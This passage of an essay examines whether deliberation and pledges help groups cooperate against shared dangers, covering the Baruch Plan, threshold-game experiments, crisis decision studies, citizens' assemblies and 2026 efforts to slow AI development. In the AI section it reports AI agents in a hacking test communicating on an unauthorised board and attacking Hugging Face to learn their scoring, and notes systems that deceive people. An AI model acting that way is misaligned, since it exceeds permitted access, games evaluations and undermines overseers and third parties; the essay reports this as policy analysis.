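Stalin's determination to have a bomb is probably the strongest of the three explanations, but the United States never tested it by offering to give up something important first. Stimson's proposal came closest, because the United States would have stopped making bombs while no other country could make them. Oppenheimer wrote in 1948 that Soviet refusal to cooperate was an essential part of the explanation, but he also criticised his own government for not approaching Soviet leaders directly, as Stimson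 had wanted. The best evidence of whether a different offer had a chance would be a private Soviet assessment of the Acheson-Lilienthal report written before Baruch changed it, if the Soviet archives contain one.

### The plan against the four tests

The plan does fairly well on timing. Two cities had already been destroyed, but governments were discussing control while only the United States had the bomb and before the arms race had produced more than a handful of weapons. The plan passes the reasons test inside the American government, where Stimson and the five consultants changed their minds after comparing alternatives. It does much worse between governments, since Molotov changed his position on inspection out of concern for appearances and Baruch hardly changed his.

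The plan failed to bring atomic energy under international control. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, adopted a small part of it. The agency oversees civilian nuclear work but does not own the world's uranium or dangerous nuclear plants.

The cost test is hard to apply because nobody gave anything up. How much the Americans were offering to sacrifice depended on whose forecast they believed. The consultants thought the American monopoly would be largely gone in five to twenty years whatever the government did, so they saw the plan as trading a temporary advantage for lasting security. Anyone who trusted Groves's forecast saw the same plan as giving up two decades of military superiority.

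## Whether talking changes what groups do

Experimenters can run a small negotiation dozens of times and change one feature, such as whether the players may talk. This kind of test is impossible for the 1946 talks, so we can't find out whether a better American offer would have changed Stalin's mind. But the players in experiments are mostly students with a few euros at stake, so the records of real governments and public assemblies matter too.

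### Paying to prevent a shared loss

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published the results of a game about preventing a catastrophe. Six students each received €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, without speaking to the others. If the fund reached €120, an average of €20 each, everyone kept the money they had left. If the fund fell short, they risked losing all of that money.

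The risk was 10, 50 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. At 10 per cent it makes sense to gamble, because a player in a group that pays nothing keeps €36 on average, compared with €20 for paying a fair share. At 50 per cent the two choices are worth the same on average, and at 90 per cent paying nothing leaves only €4. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a paper on a later experiment that repeated the game, reports that only about half the groups reached the target even when the risk was 90 per cent. The players knew the danger and could afford to prevent it, but each could hope that somebody else would pay more.

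In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) gave 240 students the same target and a 50 per cent risk, and let some groups exchange promises. A computer made everyone's choices for the first three rounds. In half the groups it took €2 a round from each player. In the rest it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, so the first three started the fourth round with €28 each and the others with €40. Half the groups of each kind could announce what they planned to give after the third round and again after the seventh. These pledges were not binding.

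| Groups that reached the target | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Rich and poor players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Overall, 13 of the 20 groups with pledges succeeded, compared with 7 of the 20 without. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine, so this is encouraging but not strong evidence that talking helps.

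Whether the unequal groups succeeded depended on what the rich players did first. In the fourth round, rich players gave an average of €3.17 in groups that later succeeded and €2.06 in groups that failed. The difference added only about €3 to the fund, so it may have mattered more as a signal, though players who gave generously early were also likely to keep doing so. Poor players did not make up for rich ones who held back. When asked afterwards, 90 per cent of the poor players and 62 per cent of the rich agreed that the rich should have given more.

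Promises may also keep cooperative people from giving up. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a similar game in which players could share how they felt and how they expected things to go. Groups did better when they could do this, because cooperative players kept paying even after the group had fallen behind. Free riders did not change their behaviour.

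### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Everyone in these games knew exactly how much the group had to pay. Barrett's theory of treaties predicted that cooperation would collapse without that knowledge. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the prediction on 400 students in groups of ten. Their game had four steps:

1. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each, and up to ten more cost €1 each. A separate €20, which players could not spend, ensured that nobody went home out of pocket.
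2. Each player proposed a total for the group and pledged a number of chips. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, but none of them was binding.
3. The players bought their chips. Each player then received €0.05 for every chip that anyone in the group had bought.
4. If the group had bought fewer chips than the threshold, every player lost €15.

In the simplest version, the threshold was 150 chips. If everyone buys 15, each player spends €6 and gets €7.50 back. A player who skips the five expensive chips saves €5 but makes the group miss the threshold, and so loses €15 plus €0.25 in returns. Nobody gains by buying less, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Everyone buying nothing is another, because one player alone cannot reach 150, which makes this a coordination game.

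In another version, a computerised spinning wheel picked a threshold between 100 and 200 chips after everyone had bought their chips. Within that range, each extra chip reduced the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to each player (15/100). The usual return added €0.05. An expensive chip therefore cost its buyer €1 and returned only €0.20, although it was worth €2 to the group of ten.

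The group would do best to buy all 200 chips. Each player would then spend €11 and get €10 back, a loss of €1, compared with €15 if nobody bought any. But uncertainty about the threshold makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, because if the other nine players all buy 20 chips, the tenth does €8 better on average by not buying the ten expensive ones.

Barrett and Dannenberg also tried versions in which the loss itself was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20. Each row below covers ten groups:

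| What players did not know | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total bought | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 |
| The size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 |
| The threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 |

When groups knew the threshold, 18 of 20 avoided the loss. The other two failed because one player in each bought far fewer chips than promised. When groups did not know the threshold, 16 of 20 bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The other four had a chance of between 7 and 20 per cent, and all four lost when they spun the wheel. Not knowing the size of the loss made no significant difference.

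All 40 groups could communicate in the same way, but they used the opportunity differently depending on whether they knew the threshold. When players knew it, most proposed exactly 150 chips, and 98 per cent bought at least as many as they had pledged. In the two versions where the threshold was unknown, players proposed and pledged more but bought only about half of what they had pledged, and 82 and 75 per cent of them broke their pledges. Their answers to a questionnaire suggest that they used proposals to get others to buy chips. Many avoided proposing 200, the best total for the group, because they thought a lower number would be more believable.

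Theory predicted that players who did not know the threshold would buy nothing, but more than a third bought exactly ten chips, which was all the cheap ones they had. This was kind to the others but did nothing to prevent the catastrophe, because even if everyone had bought ten, the total of 100 would only have reached the bottom of the range of possible thresholds.

### How much uncertainty cooperation can survive

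The same sums show how narrow the range has to be. If the possible thresholds span *R* chips, an expensive chip returns 15/*R* + 0.05 euros to its buyer. That covers its cost of €1 only if *R* is less than about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tried five ranges, again with ten groups for each:

| Threshold | Return to the buyer of one more expensive chip | Result | Players who kept their pledges |
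|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 for the chip that reaches the threshold | 8 groups safe | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 groups safe; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | No group safe | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | No group safe | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | No group safe; one had a 7% chance | 18% |

Cooperation broke down almost exactly where the theory predicted. The results in the top and bottom rows match the 2012 results, so they appear to come from the same sessions. The three middle rows are new evidence, but the paper does not independently replicate the original finding.

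The dividing line depends on the size of the loss. If the loss were €150 instead of €15, the same formula would allow a range of about 158 chips, so cooperation could be stable even with a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200. Cooperation against a danger that threatened everything the players had might therefore survive a good deal of uncertainty. But prevention might also cost far more, and the players would have to agree on how bad the loss would be.

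These experiments test promises more than deliberation. Players exchanged numbers rather than reasons, and the experimenters had already told them what every outcome was worth, so they could not learn from one another that the danger was greater than they thought or that there was a cheaper way to prevent it. Free discussion made people more cooperative in Ostrom's experiments and might also have helped the groups that did not know the threshold, but Barrett and Dannenberg did not try it.

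### Whether a late warning helps

Scientists may be able to locate a threshold more precisely as it gets closer. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether such news would rescue cooperation. They put 240 people into groups of six to play a ten-round game like Milinski's, with pledges at the start and halfway through. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these groups unexpectedly learned that the range was narrower:

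| What the group knew | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|
| $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | 61% |

The precise warning clearly led players to give more in the second half. Its effect on the chance of escape is less certain, because with only ten groups of each kind, the difference between 42 and 61 per cent could be luck. Most groups that received the warning aimed for the middle of the range. An average of $22 per player, $2 more than the middle required, would have made a group completely safe, but only two of the ten groups gave that much.

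Uncertainty did less damage here than in the poker-chip games, where almost no group had any chance. Players could watch one another pay over ten rounds, which may have built some trust. The range also started at zero, so every dollar reduced the risk a little, whereas the first 100 chips in Barrett and Dannenberg's game had no effect on it.

A warning may also bring bad news. In a larger experiment, Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, recruited 750 people online and gave each member of a five-person group 40 tokens. Some groups spent the first half of the game expecting a threshold between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned that it was close to 150. The table compares them with groups that faced the higher threshold from the start:

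| What the group knew | Groups that gave at least 150 tokens |
|---|---|
| 150 from the start | 64% |
| 100 to 200 throughout | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 135 to 165 | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 145 to 155 | 36% |

After the warning, players gave much more, and their groups' totals rose about as high as those of groups that had faced an uncertain high threshold from the start. But only five rounds remained, in which five players could give at most 100 tokens. A group that had given 50 by then needed the maximum from every player in every remaining round.

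Every group succeeded when it knew that the threshold was 100, but more than a third failed even when they knew from the start that it was 150. The higher target required three-quarters of the players' tokens and the lower one only half, so knowing the exact threshold may not be enough when prevention is expensive. This seriously limits how far Barrett and Dannenberg's hopeful 2012 result applies, because reaching 150 chips cost their players nothing overall.

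Hurlstone and colleagues also found that pledges made halfway through the game predicted a group's total better than pledges made at the start. They suggest that governments should make new climate pledges whenever a precise warning arrives. This seems sensible, but part of the improvement in prediction was automatic, because players were pledging a total for the whole game and had already paid some of it by half-time.

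### How governments decide in a crisis

Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, asked whether better decision making in a crisis leads to better results. They examined how American presidents had handled 19 crises since the Second World War, looking for seven symptoms of poor decision making identified in earlier work by Janis and the psychologist Leon Mann. The symptoms include considering too few options, ignoring the risks of the favoured one, and making no plan for what to do if it fails. Outside experts rated how each crisis had turned out. Crises handled with more of these symptoms tended to end worse for American interests and were more likely to increase international conflict.

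This fits the idea that careful reasoning helps, but there are other explanations. An especially difficult crisis may cause both muddled meetings and a bad result. People who write about a disaster also look harder for mistakes than people who write about a success, so the sources may be biased.

Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, checked the study against new evidence on the Cuban missile crisis, the best documented of the 19 cases, and found serious problems, caused mainly by the study's incomplete sources. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) returned to the case in the same issue of the journal, in *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. One badly judged crisis out of 19 would not overturn the result, but if the sources were incomplete for the best documented case, they were probably no better for the others.

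Later studies point the same way. *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996) returned to the 19 crises and found that errors were more common when leaders had no tradition of impartiality, when the group had no methodical procedures, and when its members were closed-minded or thought too highly of the group. Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, examined 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993 and had 21 experts rate the results. How leaders organised the group and how it handled information were both related to the outcome. Stress and lack of time made very little difference, which gives some hope that governments can reason in an emergency.

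These studies cover a few dozen decisions, but Jost's *Bureaucracies at War* compares national security institutions in 152 countries between 1946 and 2015. Mastro (2025), reviewing the book in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, explains that these institutions differ mainly in how advice reaches the leader. In some governments, diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers deliberate together and check one another's claims. In others, each agency reports to the leader separately, or the leader largely shuts the agencies out. Governments whose agencies deliberated together were more likely to achieve their aims in international crises, and joint deliberation predicted success better than democracy did.

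India is one of Jost's examples. In 1962 Prime Minister Nehru sidelined military advisers and escalated a border dispute with China, which led to a war that India lost. India later created a national security council, and Jost credits its information with helping to prevent mistakes in the 2001–2002 crisis with Pakistan. Pakistan's leaders kept their agencies apart because they feared a coup. In 1999 Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif approved an operation at Kargil, in Kashmir, without other agencies to check the army's claims.

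Leaders may know that joint deliberation would give them better advice and still avoid it, because well-informed officials can embarrass or even remove them. This makes Jost's comparison harder to interpret, because a leader who fears a coup may also do badly in a crisis for other reasons. Mastro objects that Jost treats officials' information as clearer in his case studies than it usually is. Officials can be wrong, and leaders often interpret accurate information to fit what they already believe.

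The outcome Jost measured is also only partly relevant to a shared danger. A government can achieve its aims at a rival's expense, or by taking a terrible risk that happens to turn out well. Two governments could deliberate carefully and still conclude that they had to race. The ratings of international conflict in the two smaller studies are more relevant. Better deliberation went with less conflict in both, although neither study tested whether rivals could reason together.

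### What became of citizens' advice

Some governments have asked ordinary people to deliberate on their behalf. In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose members by lot to resemble the population. The members hear experts and campaigners, discuss the question in small groups over several weekends, and vote on recommendations. Because members don't have to seek re-election or follow a party, assemblies come closer to the ideal of deliberation than most parliaments do, though they can only advise.

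Ireland has had the most success with citizens' assemblies. A convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair met from 2012 to 2014 and recommended same-sex marriage, which 62 per cent of voters approved in 2015. An assembly of 99 citizens and a chair then spent five weekends on the constitutional ban on abortion. In April 2017, 64 per cent of the members who voted supported abortion without restriction as to reasons. That was more liberal than many politicians had expected, but in May 2018, 66 per cent of voters voted to remove the ban. Parliament then legalised abortion on request up to 12 weeks.

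The assembly was not the only cause. Savita Halappanavar had died in 2012 after a hospital refused her an abortion during a miscarriage, and the case had turned many people against the ban. The assembly may have mattered most to cautious politicians, who learned that randomly chosen citizens would support a clear change after hearing both sides.

Voters have also rejected changes that began with such bodies. In 2015, 73 per cent voted against the convention's recommendation to lower the minimum age for presidents. In March 2024 they voted down two amendments that followed from an assembly on gender equality, though the government had softened the assembly's wording on support for carers.

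The Irish assembly of 2016 to 2018 also considered climate change. Eighty per cent of its members said they would pay higher taxes on activities that produce a lot of carbon, and 89 per cent wanted a tax on farm emissions. Parliament later committed the country to a carbon tax that rises each year, but did not tax farm emissions. Farmers are powerful in Irish politics, so the interest explanation fits this outcome.

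France asked its citizens a more expensive question. President Emmanuel Macron set up a citizens' convention on climate after protests against a fuel tax in 2018. Its 150 members met from October 2019 to June 2020 and produced 149 proposals for cutting emissions by at least 40 per cent by 2030, compared with 1990, in a fair way. Macron had promised to pass their proposals on "without filter" to parliament, to voters in a referendum, or directly into regulations. Some of the best-known proposals fared as follows:

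| Proposal | Result |
|---|---|
| Ban domestic flights where a train takes less than four hours | Parliament set the limit at two and a half hours |
| Charge buyers of new cars that weigh more than 1,400 kg | The charge began at 1,800 kg |
| Lower the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 km/h | Macron rejected it |
| Tax large dividends at 4 per cent to pay for climate measures | Macron rejected it |
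| Add climate protection to the first article of the constitution | The two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording, so there was no referendum |

In March 2021 the news site Reporterre counted only about a tenth of the proposals as adopted unchanged. Ministers claimed a much larger share because they also counted proposals they had adopted in part. At their last session the members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work.

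The members themselves avoided some hard choices. They did not propose raising the carbon tax, which had caused the protests, even though many economists consider it the cheapest way to cut emissions.

Ireland's greatest successes were on yes-or-no moral questions where change cost the government little money, and voters made the final decision by referendum. France's convention proposed dozens of measures that would have cost airlines, motorists and shareholders money, and the president could choose among them. Two countries are too few to show which difference mattered most, but Ireland's treatment of farm emissions suggests that cost was important.

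Neither country had to persuade a rival. In 2021 campaigners and researchers organised a Global Assembly of 100 people, chosen by lot from around the world, and presented its declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, though no government had promised to act on it.

### How far students can stand for states

A student in one of these games decides only for themselves, while a head of government answers to other people. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) tested whether this matters. The researchers divided each of 15 groups of 18 students into six "countries" of three, in which one member played for all three while the other two watched. Another 15 groups had six students each, who played for themselves. A group that missed its target had a 90 per cent risk of losing everything.

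In the first game, each country's representative was chosen at random, so representatives should have been much like the other players. Yet only 33 per cent of the groups with representatives reached the target, compared with 60 per cent of the groups without them. Playing for other people seems to have made the students more competitive.

Countries could then keep or replace their representatives, and everyone played two more games. After the first game, voters kept representatives who had given less than those they removed. Before the third, voters also tended to choose candidates who promised to pay less than a fair share. But other representatives increasingly made up the difference, covering it fully in 10 of 15 groups in the third game, compared with 4 in the first. The selfish countries did best, but everyone was better off than if the group had failed.

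Part of that improvement probably came from experience, since a group that lost everything in the first game could try again in the second. Governments that failed to prevent an existential catastrophe would have no second chance, so the 33 per cent from the first game, which is only 5 groups out of 15, may be a better guide to their position than the later results.

Other differences could change the results in either direction. The stakes in the games were tiny, and people with more to lose might be more careful or more suspicious. Players could see what everyone had paid after each round or game, but a government might build a weapon in secret. No player gained from another's loss, whereas military rivals often do. The experimenters also told everyone that a catastrophe was possible and how much they would lose, and governments may disagree about both.

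For these reasons, the 18 successes in 20 groups do not predict how often states would cooperate. Comparing versions of the game is more informative. The same kind of people, with the same chance to talk, nearly always cooperated when they knew the threshold and always failed when it could be anywhere in a wide range. This difference came from their incentives, which governments also face.

Fisheries could provide a better test. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that 17 regional organisations regularly negotiate catch limits, and that many fish stocks collapse if they fall below a minimum size that nobody knows exactly. Researchers could check whether governments keep to their quotas better for stocks whose minimum size scientists have estimated precisely than for stocks with vague estimates. They would have to account for scientists studying valuable fish more closely.

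Experimenters could also ask serving diplomats to play the threshold games, with some groups silent, some exchanging pledges and some free to argue for as long as they liked. If free argument helped groups that did not know the threshold, it would show that exchanging reasons can do something promises cannot. For real crises, researchers could give coders only documents written before each decision, with nothing that reveals how it turned out. The coders would then be less likely to fault a meeting just because it preceded a war.

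## What the record implies for governing AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) has most of the features that made agreement hard in the earlier cases. It is extremely valuable, and nobody knows at what point it becomes dangerous. In 2026 companies and governments began trying to coordinate on it anyway. Their efforts are a case in progress that the four positions should be able to explain.

### The nuclear analogy and its critics

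People who write about controlling AI often look to nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Critics of the comparison point out that a nuclear bomb is one kind of weapon, while AI is useful across the whole economy. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled the bomb from early on. AI also progresses faster, and no event has convinced governments of its danger as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. Scholars tend to avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race, though some see one in military uses of AI.

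The critics are especially doubtful about an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The existing agency's inspectors deal with physical materials, while software changes quickly and leaves little to inspect. Even with physical materials, the agency has had trouble enforcing its rules.

Hatz replies that people can learn from nuclear history without copying nuclear policy. Toby Ord, for example, studied how Soviet spies got past the security of the wartime bomb project. He concluded that AI developers should not put off safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, because their main ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind, leaving little time for the research. This conclusion is about how secrets leak, so it depends little on whether AI resembles nuclear weapons.

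Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz's review also covers, contrast the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve America's lead. The treaty became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until those powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

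### AI compared with earlier cases

| | Ozone treaty, 1987 | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Atomic energy, 1946 | Advanced AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to agree | Most governments whose countries used CFCs | A few laboratories | Mainly two governments | A handful of companies and at least two governments |
| Value given up | Small, with substitutes on the way | Some months of research | A decisive weapon | Military power and very large profits |
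| Checking | Instruments detect the gases in the air | Most of the work depended on one funder | Inspectors needed access to mines and plants | Software is easy to hide, large data centres less so |
| Where danger begins | Unknown, but the damage was gradual | Unknown | One bomb could destroy a city | Unknown, and the harm might be sudden |
| Time available | 13 years from the first warning to the treaty | A pause of about seven months was enough | Four years until the Soviet bomb | Disputed |

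Few companies can afford to train the most capable systems, so a small number of people could slow the field. But copying a system is much easier than building one. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers a computer needs to run it), anyone with suitable hardware can use the model and nobody can recall it. The leading companies would therefore have to slow down before many people could copy a dangerous system.

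In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) compared AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and judged it less favourable for coordination on most of them. Armies could use conventional weapons instead of poison gas, and gas carried a taboo, whereas leading in AI brings prestige. AI also has both military and commercial value, so settling either the military rivalry between governments or the commercial rivalry between companies would leave the other in place.

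The ratings are one author's judgement and may exaggerate the cost of a partial slowdown. A company that delays its next system can keep selling its current one, so slowing down costs much less than giving up AI.

Hardware is easier to check than software. A few suppliers dominate the production of advanced chips, and large training runs need big data centres. Some researchers therefore want governments to track chips roughly as they track uranium. Mauricio Baker, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, thinks this could make AI agreements about as easy to verify as some successful nuclear ones, if governments prepare the methods in advance. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Better algorithms also reduce the hardware a given system needs, so a limit on chips weakens over time.

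The time available is the hardest condition to judge. Dasdan notes that armies first used poison gas on a large scale in 1915, but governments did not agree on a comprehensive ban until 1993. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima. In both cases governments had already seen what the weapons did. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Others expect a longer wait. In a debate Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

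### From July to September 2026

On 1 July 2026 a UN panel of 40 scientists and other experts released a preliminary report on AI. According to the United Nations (2026), the panel warned that policymakers who wait for clear scientific evidence may get it only when they can no longer act. Delegations from 163 countries then met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. They made no binding commitments, and the co-chairs published a summary of the discussion. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* lists many themes that have little to do with catastrophe, such as computing power for poorer countries and the protection of children. The next meeting is due in May 2027.

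Also in July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

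On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement, and this could outrun people's ability to control it. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. It hurt nobody, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet.

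Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would host outside evaluators and give them the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states, as far as they could check compliance.

Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because AI systems were too weak then for researchers to learn much about the dangers. Current systems can act on their own and deceive people, so researchers could learn a great deal from them in an extra year or two. Amodei added that a slowdown would allow more time for public deliberation.

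Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the heads of OpenAI, Google's AI business and xAI agreed within a day. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to admit independent evaluators too, in a reply that Reece (2026) quotes in *Pacing the frontier*. But AI stocks fell that week, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale. Martin thinks each company feared that rivals would take advantage if it slowed down alone.

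Concern about catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). After the September summit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

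On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### November and the six-week delay

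Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

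*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a possible American law. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside tests and let evaluators in. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

A waiting period, like the construction rules for oil tankers, does not require anyone to know where the danger begins, so it might avoid the uncertainty that caused so many groups to fail in the threshold experiments. But a fixed wait might be too short for a system that turned out to be dangerous, and regulators would still have to decide which models counted as much stronger.

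Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building it, by at least six weeks, until January. The company would use the time to improve security and alignment (how reliably a system does what people intend). No incident had prompted the decision, and smaller research projects continued.

In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, presumably in part because Anthropic continued its research and its rivals did not stop. By this estimate, the world gains about one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waits. At that rate, which probably would not hold, Anthropic would have to wait at least fourteen years to gain the extra year Amodei had hoped for.

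### Antitrust law and the charge of self-interest

Competitors that agree to slow down may be breaking the law. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, xAI's parent company, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce found that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. A law that set the pace would largely avoid the problem, because companies would be obeying it rather than making a deal with one another.

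Such a law might also protect the companies already ahead. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked why the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race when its head called for slowing it down.

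The terms Amodei proposed are part of his answer. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which he wrote that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying a federal law should not protect a company from being sued. Neither term obviously benefits Anthropic. In October, however, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress became public, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

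A leader's motive for supporting rules matters less if the rules bind the leader at least as tightly as everyone else. DuPont expected to profit from limits on CFCs, and the ozone treaty still worked. But outsiders must be able to check the leader's claims about what is safe.

Mowshowitz is more worried about the strategy behind the proposals. Anthropic says it sets an example of safety for other companies, and that this works best if it leads the field. Mowshowitz objects that staying ahead also pushes its rivals to go faster.

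### China and the price of a deal

Amodei rejects a general pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The reply to those who cite China as a reason not to slow down at all is that the United States has enough of a lead to take precautions and other ways to hold China back. Amodei therefore wants to seek agreement with China on safety while keeping American export controls.

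The Soviet Union rejected terms that seemed to preserve America's lead, and China could object to this plan for the same reason. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Simon Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. It recommends that the United States be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a deal that slows both countries. Like the tariffs in Barrett's theory of treaties, the threat would make staying out worse than joining. It would work only if China believed both that the threat was real and that the pressure would stop once China signed.

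Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, whose proposal Hatz describes, suggest that even without a treaty, rival powers could deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to attack each other's AI infrastructure. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after mutual assured destruction. Each side would still need accurate information about what the other was building, and a mistaken report could provoke an attack.

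### How quickly cheating comes to light

Amodei's first step, putting evaluators inside companies, is meant to make promises checkable. Banks already work with government supervisors in a similar way.

The payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma show how much quick detection can help. Suppose two companies get 3 a month each while both hold back and 2 each while both race. A company that races in secret while the other holds back gets 4. They agree to slow down, and if either catches the other cheating, both race from then on. Suppose also that each month counts δ times as much as the month before, and that cheating stays hidden for *D* months. Keeping the agreement is then at least as good as cheating if

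3 ≥ 4(1 − δ^*D*) + 2δ^*D*, or δ^*D* ≥ ½.

If δ is 0.9, the agreement can survive six months of undetected cheating. If companies expect the race to end sooner, the future counts for less and δ falls. At 0.8, the agreement fails if cheating stays hidden for more than three months. So evaluators have to detect cheating faster as the end of the race approaches, and an agreement is easier to start early.

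An evaluator who can find cheating within weeks will also see a company's most valuable secrets. Companies may accept this from a neutral organisation bound to confidentiality. Governments face the inspection problem that blocked many arms treaties, because Beijing might see an evaluator whom Washington trusted as a spy. Jeffrey Ding, another scholar in Hatz's review, studied American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that sharing complex safety technology required great trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

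Engineers may be able to reduce the problem, as they did with the sensor at the Soviet missile factory. Alan Hickey draws on that treaty to argue for making permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. A device that reported only how many chips a data centre was using for training would serve a similar purpose. A limit on the size of training runs would not require separating military from civilian AI, which Dasdan doubts anyone could do.

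### What the four positions make of 2026

People who think competition decides the outcome can point to the gap between the companies' words and actions. Four rival companies called for a slower pace in September, but by early December the main delay any of them had announced amounted to two or three days, by forecasters' estimates. The White House accord is voluntary. But the attempt to slow down is only a few months old, and the Washington naval treaty also followed years of expensive warship building.

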